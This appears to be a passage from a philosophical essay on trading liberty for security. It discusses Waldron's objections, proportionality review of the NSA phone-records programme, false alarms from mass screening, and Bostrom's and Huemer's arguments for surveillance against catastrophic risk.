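The best reply is that the threat has changed how much safety people must give up to keep their liberties, even if it has not changed the value of those liberties. When gas becomes more expensive, people value a warm house as much as before, but most of them turn the heating down. Vermeule (2016), in *Trading liberty for security*, argues that refusing to respond to new evidence is irrational, and that fear can be useful because it gets governments to adapt. This answers anyone who thinks that liberties should never change, but it does not settle how far they should. A family with a newborn baby may pay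 the higher gas bill and save on something else. Waldron himself expects people to give up a little liberty and become a little braver.

People also have to judge the new level of risk accurately. In a later essay for The New York Review of Books, Waldron discusses a poll taken a few weeks after the attacks, in which the average respondent saw a 20 per cent chance of being injured by terrorists within a year. The lawyers David Cole and Jules Lobel say the risk would not have been that high even with an attack on the same scale every day. Posner and Vermeule answer that judges panic too, which may be true but does not make the respondents' estimate more accurate.

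Waldron also warns against the opposite mistake of comparing terrorism with drowning in the bath and concluding that nobody should worry. On 11 September, 99.999 per cent of Americans survived. Three such attacks would have left the figure at 99.997 per cent, yet no country would dismiss them. He concludes that security is partly a collective good, an environment in which people can deal with one another and get on with their lives, so individual odds of death do not fully measure it.

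### Rights as weights

*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) summarises Waldron's second objection, which is that civil liberties are rights. He argues that anyone who treats rights as trumps, as Dworkin does, or as side constraints, as Nozick does, cannot simply add up points of liberty and security as in the railway example.

Defenders of weighing can reply that almost everyone lets rights give way at some point. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule say that violations that are intolerable in normal times become tolerable when the stakes are higher. Waldron disagrees about torture, which he would forbid even if it were the only way to find a ticking bomb. In *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, Mendus (2012) shares his disgust at how readily commentators accepted torture after 2001, but denies that this shows torture is wrong in every possible case. She considers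 his absolutism naive advice for politicians.

Even if Mendus is right, rights may still carry more weight than other interests. Dworkin allowed a right to be overridden in a catastrophe, but not for a small gain in the general good. An official who wants to detain someone without trial therefore has to show more than a slight net benefit.

### Whose liberty, and whose safety

Another defect of the railway scores is that a liberty score of 70 could describe a country where everyone has lost a little freedom, or one where most people have lost nothing and a small minority has lost nearly everything. Waldron warns that a proposal to balance "our" liberty against "our" security may really exchange the liberty of a few for the safety of the majority.

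An essay in The New York Review of Books compares three cases. A driver who has to wear a seat belt gives up some freedom and is safer as a result. Airline passengers all go through the same checks because nobody knows which of them is dangerous, so each shares the burden and the benefit. In the third case, a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss, and the crew removes the men. They lose liberty, while any gain in security goes to other people. In *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, Luban (2014) denies that exchanging other people's rights for one's own security is a trade-off at all.

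The minority may lose safety as well as liberty, even if the policy makes other people safer. In September 2002 American officials detained Maher Arar, an innocent Canadian engineer who was changing planes in New York, and sent him by way of Jordan to Syria, where the authorities imprisoned him for a year and tortured him.

Waldron anticipates the reply that politics always creates winners and losers, as when a new road brings customers to some restaurants and ruins others. He answers that the stakes are much higher here, and that rights are meant to limit the sacrifices a majority can demand. Posner and Vermeule argue in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracies are no more likely to fail minorities in an emergency than in normal times. A student note in the same law review, *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, offers the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as a counterexample,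 and argues that neither peacetime prejudice nor rational concern about national security fully explains it. But even if Posner and Vermeule are right, a minority that also suffers in peacetime has no less reason to complain.

A stronger reply is that some dangers do come from a few people. When doctors quarantine a man with a deadly infection, he loses his liberty to protect others because he is the one who poses the danger. This justifies some unequal burdens, as long as the evidence concerns the person who bears them, as the patient's test result does. By contrast, the Justice Department detained thousands of young Arab and Muslim men in 2001 and 2002 because, as Cole puts it, their religion, ethnicity or appearance resembled that of the hijackers.

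### Security against the state

Waldron's fourth objection is that restricting liberty usually gives the state more power, which it can use for purposes other than fighting terrorism. People may become safer from terrorists but less safe from their own government. The Posner-Vermeule graph leaves out this risk if its security axis measures only protection *by* the state. It then shows maximum security where people have no liberty, even though someone with no liberty has no protection against the police.

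*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* gives this worry some support, tentatively concluding that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics. Posner and Vermeule, however, find no evidence in American history of a "ratchet", in which governments take powers in an emergency and never give them back. In *Libertarian Panics*, Vermeule (2005) says the standard history of civil liberties describes a series of panics about security, and argues that the public can also panic about lost liberty and block measures it needs.

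Both points are fair, but they do not remove the danger. A government that gives its powers back after five years can still abuse them in the meantime. The public may also find it hard to tell whether it has, because, as *Who Holds the Balance* (Sagar, 2009) points out, the executive's control over state secrets can frustrate even a later review. A better reply is that abuse of power is a harm like any other, and can be counted among the changes in people's chances of enjoying what they value. But the size of that harm depends on who is watching the officials, so the case for a new power gets weaker if judges also defer to the people who hold it. Waldron himself has little faith in judges, who he says usually prove "more executive-minded than the executive" in emergencies.

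### Symbolic safety

Waldron's last objection is that people who call for a new balance often have no idea whether it will reduce the threat. They may want revenge, or the comfort of seeing the government do something. Cole and Lobel suspected the Justice Department of this, because its website listed 515 deportations among its successes against terrorism. They argued that the deportees must have been cleared of terrorism, since the FBI did not normally allow suspects to be deported.

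Reassurance has some value, since even a useless patrol can help an elderly man sleep better. It could justify a poster or a patrol, but hardly the detention of innocent people. A more serious defence of unproven measures is that officials have to act before the evidence is in, and that a successful measure leaves little evidence of what it prevented. By 2007 the United States had suffered no further major attack since September 11, and the administration took the credit. Waldron notes that this was awkward for Cole and Lobel, who claimed both that the government had thwarted almost no real plots and that its methods were making an attack more likely. But the absence of attacks did not prove the administration right either, because al-Qaeda may not have been trying. The benefits of surveillance should be measured, and officials who cannot yet measure them should at least say what they expect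 them to be.

### Four connections

These objections mostly concern how security measures reduce liberty. Daemen argues that security and liberty can each undermine or support the other, and finds all four relationships in the pandemic. Each is easiest to see with a different conception of freedom.

Freedom can reduce security. In early 2020, meeting a friend carried a risk of infection, so people's freedom to move about near one another endangered their health. The conflict is clear if freedom is the absence of external obstacles, as Hobbes held, because every unobstructed movement then counts as freedom, including movements that spread disease. His view also suggests a remedy, which is for the state to obstruct such movements.

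Increasing security can reduce freedom, as it did when governments banned religious services and promoted contact-tracing apps. Daemen uses the liberal idea of basic liberties to explain why closing a church needs a much better justification than closing a car park, even though a Hobbesian can say that both stop people from going somewhere. Health security can also improve without a loss of freedom, for instance when congregations decide to meet online or the virus recedes in summer.

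Freedom can also support security. Democracies and dictatorships both imposed quarantines and restricted gatherings, and people under either might have spent just as long indoors. But citizens had less reason to fear that the rules served somebody else's interests if they could vote their rulers out and if courts and parliaments could check those rulers. The republican conception of freedom captures this difference, and Pettit even uses "security against interference on an arbitrary basis" as another name for freedom.

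Finally, security can support freedom. Many of the first people to get a vaccine had spent months in isolation, and some described the injection as a liberation. The law may not have kept them at home, so a Hobbesian would struggle to explain what freedom they had gained. On Sen's view, they had gained the ability to see their friends *and* stay healthy. Some of them could have done both before the vaccine, but they stayed at home because they had no way of knowing that.

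Daemen concludes that the trade-off thesis is misguided because it treats freedom and security as a zero-sum game. This is a good criticism of anyone who assumes that new safety must reduce liberty, but it is weaker against Posner and Vermeule's more careful version, which applies only at the frontier. In a passage that Blackman quotes, they concede that the two values can be "complements as well as substitutes". Wittes (2011), in *Against A Crude Balance*, instead calls the relationship a "hostile symbiosis", and remarks that people keep using the image of balance even as they reject it.

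This difference affects which measures officials consider. An official who assumes a fixed trade-off between security and liberty will debate how many people may attend a service. Daemen would also have her improve the ventilation, add hospital beds, and reduce the chance that new diseases spread from animals to people. These measures can increase both security and liberty, and many of them have to start years before an outbreak.

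### Too much security

Daemen shows that security *can* undermine itself. Sætra (2022) goes further in *The ethics of trading privacy for security*. He agrees that privacy and liberty are worth little without some security, but says that trying to push security beyond the required level erodes both, which in turn threatens security.

Sætra argues that when a state uses modern technology to trade privacy for safety, it also reduces liberty. On the narrowest view of liberty, a man whom the police secretly watch loses none, because he can still do everything he could do before. But Sætra replies that people change their behaviour when they know that someone may be watching. Even a poster of a pair of eyes reduces antisocial behaviour. This effect is welcome if it stops people from dropping litter, but less so if it stops them from going to a protest. He adds that people need some privacy to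 develop minds of their own, and that whoever holds information about them has power over them. If a state collects enough information about its citizens, they become less willing to criticise the state and less able to resist it, and so less secure against it.

This is plausible for the most extensive programmes, such as Total Information Awareness, the US Department of Defense's plan to mine financial, medical and educational records for signs of terrorism, which the press revealed in 2002. It is much less plausible for Sætra's other example, an imaginary app that records which phones have been within a metre of each other, keeps the list on the phone for 14 days, and sends the government only anonymous data about movements. Such an app might raise safety well above any minimum without giving officials much power over anyone. Sætra also does not explain how to determine the "required level".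 His claim is best read as a warning that the gains from surveillance can turn into losses. The danger depends more on what officials can learn and do with the data than on how safe people already are.

In *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* (2007), the political theorist Mark Neocleous argues that the balance between security and liberty is a liberal myth, which hides the fact that liberalism's central concept has always been security, not liberty. He concludes that liberals cannot effectively resist demands for more security, and he wants critics to challenge the concept of security itself. Daemen takes him to suggest that calling anything a security issue almost inevitably invites the state to restrict freedom.

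This is partly right. The European Convention on Human Rights lists national security and public safety among the grounds for limiting rights, so an official who can describe a problem in those terms has already met one legal requirement. But "almost inevitably" goes too far. Vaccines and ventilation made people's health more secure without requiring anyone to stay at home, and Americans use the Fourth Amendment's promise that they will be "secure in their persons" to resist police searches. The word is also worth keeping because it describes what a woman asks of the police when her former husband has threatened to kill her. She can say what she fears, who might do it, and what she wants done about it, and officials who appeal to security can reasonably be held to the same standard.

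### Particular freedoms and particular risks

Suppose a choir of forty wants to rehearse indoors during an outbreak. Asking whether liberty or security matters more won't help the town council decide whether to allow it. Most of the singers live alone and see few other people, so they are mainly risking their own health for an evening they enjoy. That is a personal trade-off, like the driver's, and there is a good case for letting them make it themselves.

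Six of the singers, however, work in a care home. Its residents would share the risk without the pleasure, and some of them could die. The council can find out how likely the six are to carry the infection to work, and whether a test before each shift would catch it. If it would, everyone can sing. If no reliable test exists, the council could ask the six not to sing with the others until the outbreak ends. They would lose something the other thirty-four keep, but the council could give them a reason that concerns their own jobs and the lives of people they know.

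## What a particular restriction must show, and what surveillance has delivered

Courts in many countries expect governments to justify a restriction as specifically as the council could justify asking six singers to stay away. When a measure limits a right, judges apply the proportionality test, which consists of four questions. German courts developed the test, and the European Court of Human Rights and the highest courts of Canada, Israel and South Africa use versions of it. American judges mostly rely on other tests, which often overlap with this one.

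1. Legitimate aim: does the measure serve a purpose that could justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does it help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: would something else achieve the purpose about as well while limiting the right less?
4. Proportionality in the strict sense: is the gain worth the loss?

The last three questions correspond to steps 3, 4 and 5 of the argument for a restriction. The order is practical because if a measure does no good, there is no benefit to weigh against the loss of liberty or privacy.

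Judges usually find a measure suitable if it helps even a little, so most cases depend on the last two questions and on who has to produce the evidence. *Privacy as Liberty and Security* (2023) places that burden on whoever carries out the surveillance. It argues that a general appeal to collective security is not enough and that each instance of surveillance needs its own justification based on evidence. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks similarly wanted the executive to show that a power the American government gained afterwards "actually materially enhances security". Placing the burden on the government is also fair for practical reasons, because officials hold the evidence and no citizen can prove that a secret programme has never stopped an attack.

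### Twelve success stories

The American government's bulk collection of phone records is a good test case because outsiders with access to classified files have examined what it achieved. The National Security Agency (NSA) began the collection in late 2001. From May 2006, a special court that meets in secret approved it under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. Certain phone companies gave the agency nearly all their call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said, and the agency kept them for five years. The public found out in June 2013, when The Guardian published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

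Nobody disputed that preventing terrorism was a legitimate aim. To show that the programme served it, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which this programme or a related one had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with members from both parties, examined all twelve in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) and sorted them by the kind of help the records gave. Some cases fell under more than one heading.

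| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
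| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already reading the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi wrote to him from Colorado for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI followed Zazi to New York, where he abandoned the plot after realising that the authorities were watching him. The phone records supplied the number of one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man and did not arrest him until January 2010. The surveillance that stopped the plot targeted a particular courier and then a particular suspect.

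The one suspect the records arguably uncovered was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in its open investigations. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2020 but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. It added that the classified record did not support any impression officials may have given that the collection produced the evidence at his trial.

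The agencies chose the twelve cases, so the list probably shows the programme at its best. A review of cases cannot detect attacks that people never attempted because they feared the NSA, and it cannot rule out a future success. But it is good evidence of how much the records had added to actual investigations. The programme was suitable by the lenient standard that judges use, since investigators save time when they learn that a foreign plot has no American side. The Board doubted that this benefit could justify collecting everybody's records, because it arises in cases where there is no threat to the country.

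In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which the NSA had to ask phone companies for records connected to a particular suspect. The new system produced only 15 intelligence reports, according to the Board's (PCLOB's) 2020 report, and gave the FBI information it did not already have only twice. Changes in technology partly explain these low numbers. Still, the result is evidence against the view that the old programme failed only because it collected too much.

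### Whether something narrower would have worked

Without bulk collection, the FBI could still demand a suspect's phone records from his phone company with a subpoena or a "national security letter", which requires no judge's approval. Bulk collection was faster, and it reached back five years, while companies had to keep records for only eighteen months. It also let analysts see the contacts of a suspect's contacts. Investigators who request records individually may never ask for those of an innocent-looking number that a suspect often calls, and so may never learn that its owner also talks to a second suspect.

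These advantages exist in theory, but the Board found little sign that they had produced results the FBI could not have obtained through ordinary requests.

Defenders of the programme had a better example from before it existed. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, was living in San Diego and phoning an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where the caller was. Robert Mueller, who ran the FBI from 2001 to 2013, testified that the bulk records would have given investigators an opportunity to prevent the attacks. The Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who had been calling it, and that the CIA knew Mihdhar had a visa for the United States but failed to tell the FBI. The example shows that phone records can be valuable, but not that the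 government needed to collect everyone's.

A programme can be reformed instead of being ended or left as it is. Solove (2011) argues in *Nothing to Hide* that protecting privacy seldom means giving up a security measure and usually means supervising and regulating it. He complains that people argue about privacy and security as if they could have only one of them. He thinks the question in law is too often whether to protect privacy, when it should be how.

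The Board recommended shutting the programme down, but it also proposed four changes that the government could make at once. The NSA would keep records for three years instead of five, and look no further than a suspect's contacts and their contacts. It would send its grounds for suspecting each number to the court for review. Its analysts would also need such grounds to search the results of earlier searches, which they had been free to search without them. All five members backed these changes, including Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, who wanted the programme to continue. Brand said the changes would preserve the programme's operational value. She thus came close to conceding that the existing programme failed the necessity test, because she thought a less intrusive version would work as well.

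Sometimes a new design can remove most of a conflict. The Dutch philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel argued in 2012 that people who cannot meet two moral demands at once also have a duty to look for an invention or arrangement that would let them meet both in future. Airport body scanners are an example. Some early machines showed American security officers a detailed image of each passenger's naked body. Passengers objected, and officials could have insisted that catching bombers required such images. By the middle of 2013, the scanners in use had software that marked any suspicious spot on a generic outline of a person, so officers could still find hidden objects without seeing anyone naked.

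The duty is only to look for an alternative, and the search may fail or the alternative may just move the problem elsewhere. One proposal was to leave the phone records with the companies until the NSA had a reason to ask for them. Brand thought this would work only if Congress forced companies to keep records for longer, which would make the data available for many purposes besides national security.

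Supervision also has limits. The government had assured the secret court that software would stop analysts from viewing records for unapproved numbers. In 2009 the court concluded that the NSA's systems had never been properly designed to follow the rules. Brand drew some comfort from the same episode because the government had reported the violations itself and corrected them under the court's supervision, years before the leak. Both points are right, but when oversight depends on self-reporting, outsiders cannot know how many violations go unreported.

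Supervision also requires a body with enough members to act. The Board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, while the NSA kept collecting records. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Anyone who accepts a power on the condition that an independent body supervises it has good reason to want the power suspended when that body cannot act.

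### False alarms

Many programmes search a large population for a few dangerous people. Suppose that 100 of a country's 100 million people are planning attacks, and a computer test examines everyone's records. It correctly flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else.

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

An official could truthfully say that the test gives the right answer for 99.9 per cent of the population, even though only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. Most alarms are false because plotters are so rare, which statisticians call a low base rate.

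The test still raises the chance that a given person is a plotter from one in a million to one in a thousand among those flagged. Whether that is useful depends on what the police do next. Spending ten minutes on each file would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten officers, and most people would think that worthwhile to find 99 plotters. But if the police detained everyone on the list for a week, they would lock up 100,000 innocent people.

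A second test with the same error rates would leave about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice they are often related. Solove imagines a man who buys several books on how to make methamphetamine because he is writing a novel about someone who makes it. If one test flags him for his book orders, another will probably flag him for his internet searches.

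Starting with a smaller group helps more. Suppose ordinary detective work has produced a list of 10,000 people, 50 of whom are plotters. The same test would flag about 50 plotters and only 10 innocent people. But the other 50 plotters are not on the list, so they would never be tested. That is the best argument for testing everyone, and its strength depends on how many dangerous people detectives would miss.

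Before NSA analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that it was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then follow its contacts outwards for three steps. The Board illustrated the effect by supposing that each number had been in touch with 75 others over five years, which yields 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and more than 400,000 at the third. In 2012 the NSA used about 300 starting numbers, so the system could have gathered the full calling records of some 1.5 million people in a year. The true totals would be lower, because people who know each other share contacts. Even so, two customers who have phoned the same pharmacy are only two steps apart, and the link is evidence of almost nothing about either of them.

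### What people on file lose

Solove distinguishes two defences of a programme that collects personal information. One is to deny that it harms anybody's privacy, and the other is to admit the harm and argue that the benefits are greater. Only the second addresses strict proportionality, and it needs a full list of the harms.

Exposed secrets are one entry on that list. The novelist may have no secrets, but his records give officials a distorted picture of him, and if the file is secret he cannot correct it. He may be unable to board a plane and never learn why. Officials may also collect his information for one purpose and later use it for another. Solove compares this situation to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court keeps a file on a man and will not tell him what is in it. The law professor Ann Bartow thinks that privacy advocates need "dead bodies" to make people care. Solove, like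 Moore, answers that small intrusions add up, and he compares them to pollution.

Abuse can be far worse. From the 1950s the FBI spied on and harassed political groups, first communists and later also the civil rights movement. Agents recorded evidence of Martin Luther King's affairs and sent the recordings to him and his wife. Solove recounts that the agents threatened to release the recordings unless King killed himself. The Board saw no evidence that the NSA had misused phone records in any such way, but the possibility of such abuse still counts against collecting them.

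Lawyers call the self-censorship that Sætra describes a chilling effect. Neither the Board nor Cook had measured the programme's effect, but the Board expected one, for instance on people who might talk to journalists. Cook objected that her colleagues were worrying about a programme that did not exist, since the NSA did not receive the names that went with the numbers.

Two studies tried to do so by using the Snowden disclosures as a natural experiment, because people's knowledge of the surveillance changed abruptly in June 2013. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by nearly 30 per cent when the disclosures began, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance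 and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's figures on search volumes in several countries. They asked people to rate how likely various search terms were to get someone into trouble with the American government. Searches for the terms rated risky fell by a few per cent after the disclosures.

Both studies are suggestive, but page views and search totals do not show who stopped reading or why. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 had drawn unusual attention to terrorism, so interest was likely to fall by the summer anyway. Penney compared the Wikipedia articles he studied with others on less sensitive subjects, which helps to rule out a general fall in the site's traffic, but not a fall in news about terrorism. The disclosures also covered several programmes at once, so it is unclear how much of either drop was due to the phone records. The studies support the modest claim that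 some people avoid lawful reading when they think officials may be watching.

The programme chilled nobody while it was secret, so a defender might blame the leak for this loss. If so, the government can prevent the loss only by keeping citizens ignorant of what it does, and Snowden showed how quickly that can fail.

### Deterrence and rare successes

Publicity can also make surveillance more effective, because people are deterred only by surveillance they know about or suspect. Prevented crimes are hard to count, but for common crimes researchers can estimate the number by comparing places.

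Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas did this for security cameras in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a review of forty years of research. They included only studies that measured crime before and after installation, both in an area that got cameras and in a similar area that did not. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in the areas with cameras, relative to the others. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. They worked better when somebody watched the pictures live, and when the authorities combined them with other measures, such as better lighting.

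This is stronger evidence than a list of success stories, because it can account for thefts that the cameras deterred. But the authorities usually chose where to put the cameras, so the two areas may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Where new lights or guards arrived with the cameras, it is hard to tell which of them caused any change in crime. We can also learn little from an average over forty years about cameras that recognise faces, which may catch more offenders and certainly take away more privacy.

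The results affect whether a particular scheme is suitable. They give a council good evidence that cameras in a car park will make people's cars more secure, but a council that wants cameras in a nightclub district to prevent stabbings cannot rely on the 13 per cent figure.

Terrorist attacks are too rare for this method, so some officials compared the phone records to fire insurance or a burglar alarm, which can be worth having even if there has never been a fire or a break-in. Brand agreed that the value of a preventive programme might not be clear until the next large plot.

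A simple calculation gives this reply some support. Suppose that in any year the programme has a 1 per cent chance of stopping an attack that would kill 3,000 people. On average it saves 30 lives a year, but the chance of no success in seven years is 0.99⁷, or about 93 per cent. So we should expect seven years without a foiled plot even if the programme is well worth having.

The Board answered that there had been plots to detect. The programme gave no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square the following year. If it detected half of all such plots, it would miss three in a row only one time in eight. These failures are evidence against a high rate of detection, but they don't rule out a small chance of preventing an enormous attack.

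But this reasoning would support almost any programme. If the yearly chance of success is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the programme saves an average of 0.3 lives a year, and seven years without a success would be likely at either rate. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and a householder can test an alarm by opening a window. The agencies could have run a similar test by putting the phone records of people involved in past plots through the system and counting how many plotters and how many innocent people it picked out. Brand herself wanted the government to reassess the programme formally and regularly.

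How much evidence a restriction needs depends on how much people lose by it. The Board said that if the programme's effects on privacy had been minor, the chance of a future success might have been reason enough to keep it. The majority thought the effects were serious and asked for strong proof that the programme worked. Brand thought the intrusion was small, because people looked at only a tiny fraction of the records and the database consisted of "numbers with no names attached". Her first point is good, because an unread record does much less harm than a read one. Her second is weaker, because the government could find the names when it wanted them. The FBI had only a phone number for Moalin at first, and it identified him with a national security letter and database checks.

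## Whether catastrophic risk changes the answer

If an attack would kill all eight billion people alive, even a programme with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it would save 8,000 lives on average. So someone who wants firm evidence before the state collects her phone records may still make an exception for dangers of this size.

The case for an exception relies on security being a meta-value. In the table for Elena, whose city wanted to store her phone's movements, a gain in one row could make up for a loss in another. The end of civilisation would destroy what she and everyone else value in every row, leaving no gain to make up for the losses. People therefore have a reason to want to prevent it whatever they value, including privacy.

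### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept us from drawing a black one.

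An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb. Governments could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why. They could have confiscated glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, the police raid homes and execute people for possessing banned materials, and many cities are still destroyed.

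His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

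1. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Improving people's motives would not help much either, because a handful of destructive people might be enough to cause one. He guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. A general solution would therefore need extremely effective preventive policing, to stop individuals who make weapons at home, and strong global governance, to deal with cases in which states have reasons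 to be destructive, for example because whoever strikes first will win. Watching citizens does little about the cases involving states and could even make them worse.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be nearly $1.1 trillion a year. He suggests that savings on ordinary crime might cover it. But the $140 figure is an assumption about how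 far prices might fall, and the calculation leaves out the loss of privacy and liberty, which most people would mind.

The system would also have to be astonishingly reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the monitors stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight cities would be lost. Civilisation could survive that. But if a single success would kill everyone, a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 would require a tiny miss rate:

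(1 − miss rate)^8,000 = 0.99, so miss rate ≈ 0.00000126

The monitors could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. A single country that refused to take part could defeat the scheme, so Bostrom compares a state that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Readers often take this as a proposal. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author admits he was "a little sloppy" in calling this a proposal, but still denies that even a terrible biological weapon would make mass surveillance necessary. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that there is *a* reason to develop these powers, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

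This is more demanding than it sounds because, as he points out, a surveillance system would take years to build, while the world might have only days between the publication of a dangerous discovery and its use. Governments that waited for proof could be too late, so they might need to build the system in advance, even if they left it mostly switched off.

### Huemer's argument

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher, reached a similar position while looking for the best argument against his own views. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he observes that technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm. For example, hijackers used passenger jets to destroy skyscrapers. If these trends continue far enough, one person will be able to destroy everything, and someone among eight billion people will want to.

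He also calculates that if humanity lasts another million years with a population of eight billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, 100 trillion people will live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most of us would laugh at anyone who worried about a risk that small. Even if we count only people already alive, the expected loss is 8,000.

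Huemer doubts that controlling the most dangerous technologies would be enough, because people may not foresee them all. He also doubts that defences would keep up, since destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. The remaining option he sees is constant surveillance of everyone, especially government officials. He does not welcome this and ends by asking readers for a better idea.

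Some of them replied that governments have been far more dangerous than individuals. Huemer answered that nearly everyone wants the species to survive, so a decision that requires many people's agreement is much safer than one that any individual can make. He would expect humanity to be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it, but to last vastly longer if only the largest governments could.

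This is a good answer about extinction, but the argument still depends on where technology is heading. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any discovery will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He does not claim to know which is true. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would have to learn a good deal of chemistry before they realised that a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight. The example shows that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but gives us no reason to think that ours is.

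### A probability as well as a stake

Even if avoiding a catastrophe matters more than anything else, the value of a measure depends on how much it changes the chance of one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a black ball will appear this century, a 90 per cent chance that someone will use it if nobody is watching, and a 50 per cent chance that universal monitoring would stop them. Monitoring then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 4.5 percentage points, an enormous benefit. If the chance of a black ball is instead one in 1,000, the reduction is a hundred times smaller.

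An official who mentions only the size of the disaster skips all three estimates. In effect, he gives preventing catastrophe absolute priority over every other goal, so that the slightest reduction in risk justifies any restriction. The same reasoning would justify *banning* surveillance if there were the slightest chance that it would lead to a worldwide dictatorship.

### Rights with a threshold

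Many people would reject this kind of multiplication because they think rights should hold even when violating them would do more good. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, many philosophers find this fanatical and prefer a "threshold" view, which holds that violating rights can be justified only if respecting them would have bad enough consequences. On one version of the view, officials may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand.

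The threshold can be the same for every right or rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold seems more sensible for surveillance, because it should take less to justify copying someone's phone records than to justify torturing them.

It is hard to say why the threshold for torture should be a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. Alexander criticises threshold deontology in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the view, says Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are "ad hoc and arbitrary" additions that save a theory from counterexamples. Thresholds also have strange results. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, someone could push one more person into danger and make it permissible to torture an innocent man to save them all.

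A defender can reply that pushing someone into danger is itself a wrong, and that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. No particular birthday turns a child into an adult, but a six-year-old is clearly a child. Likewise, the death of eight billion people exceeds any threshold that someone who believes in thresholds would accept.

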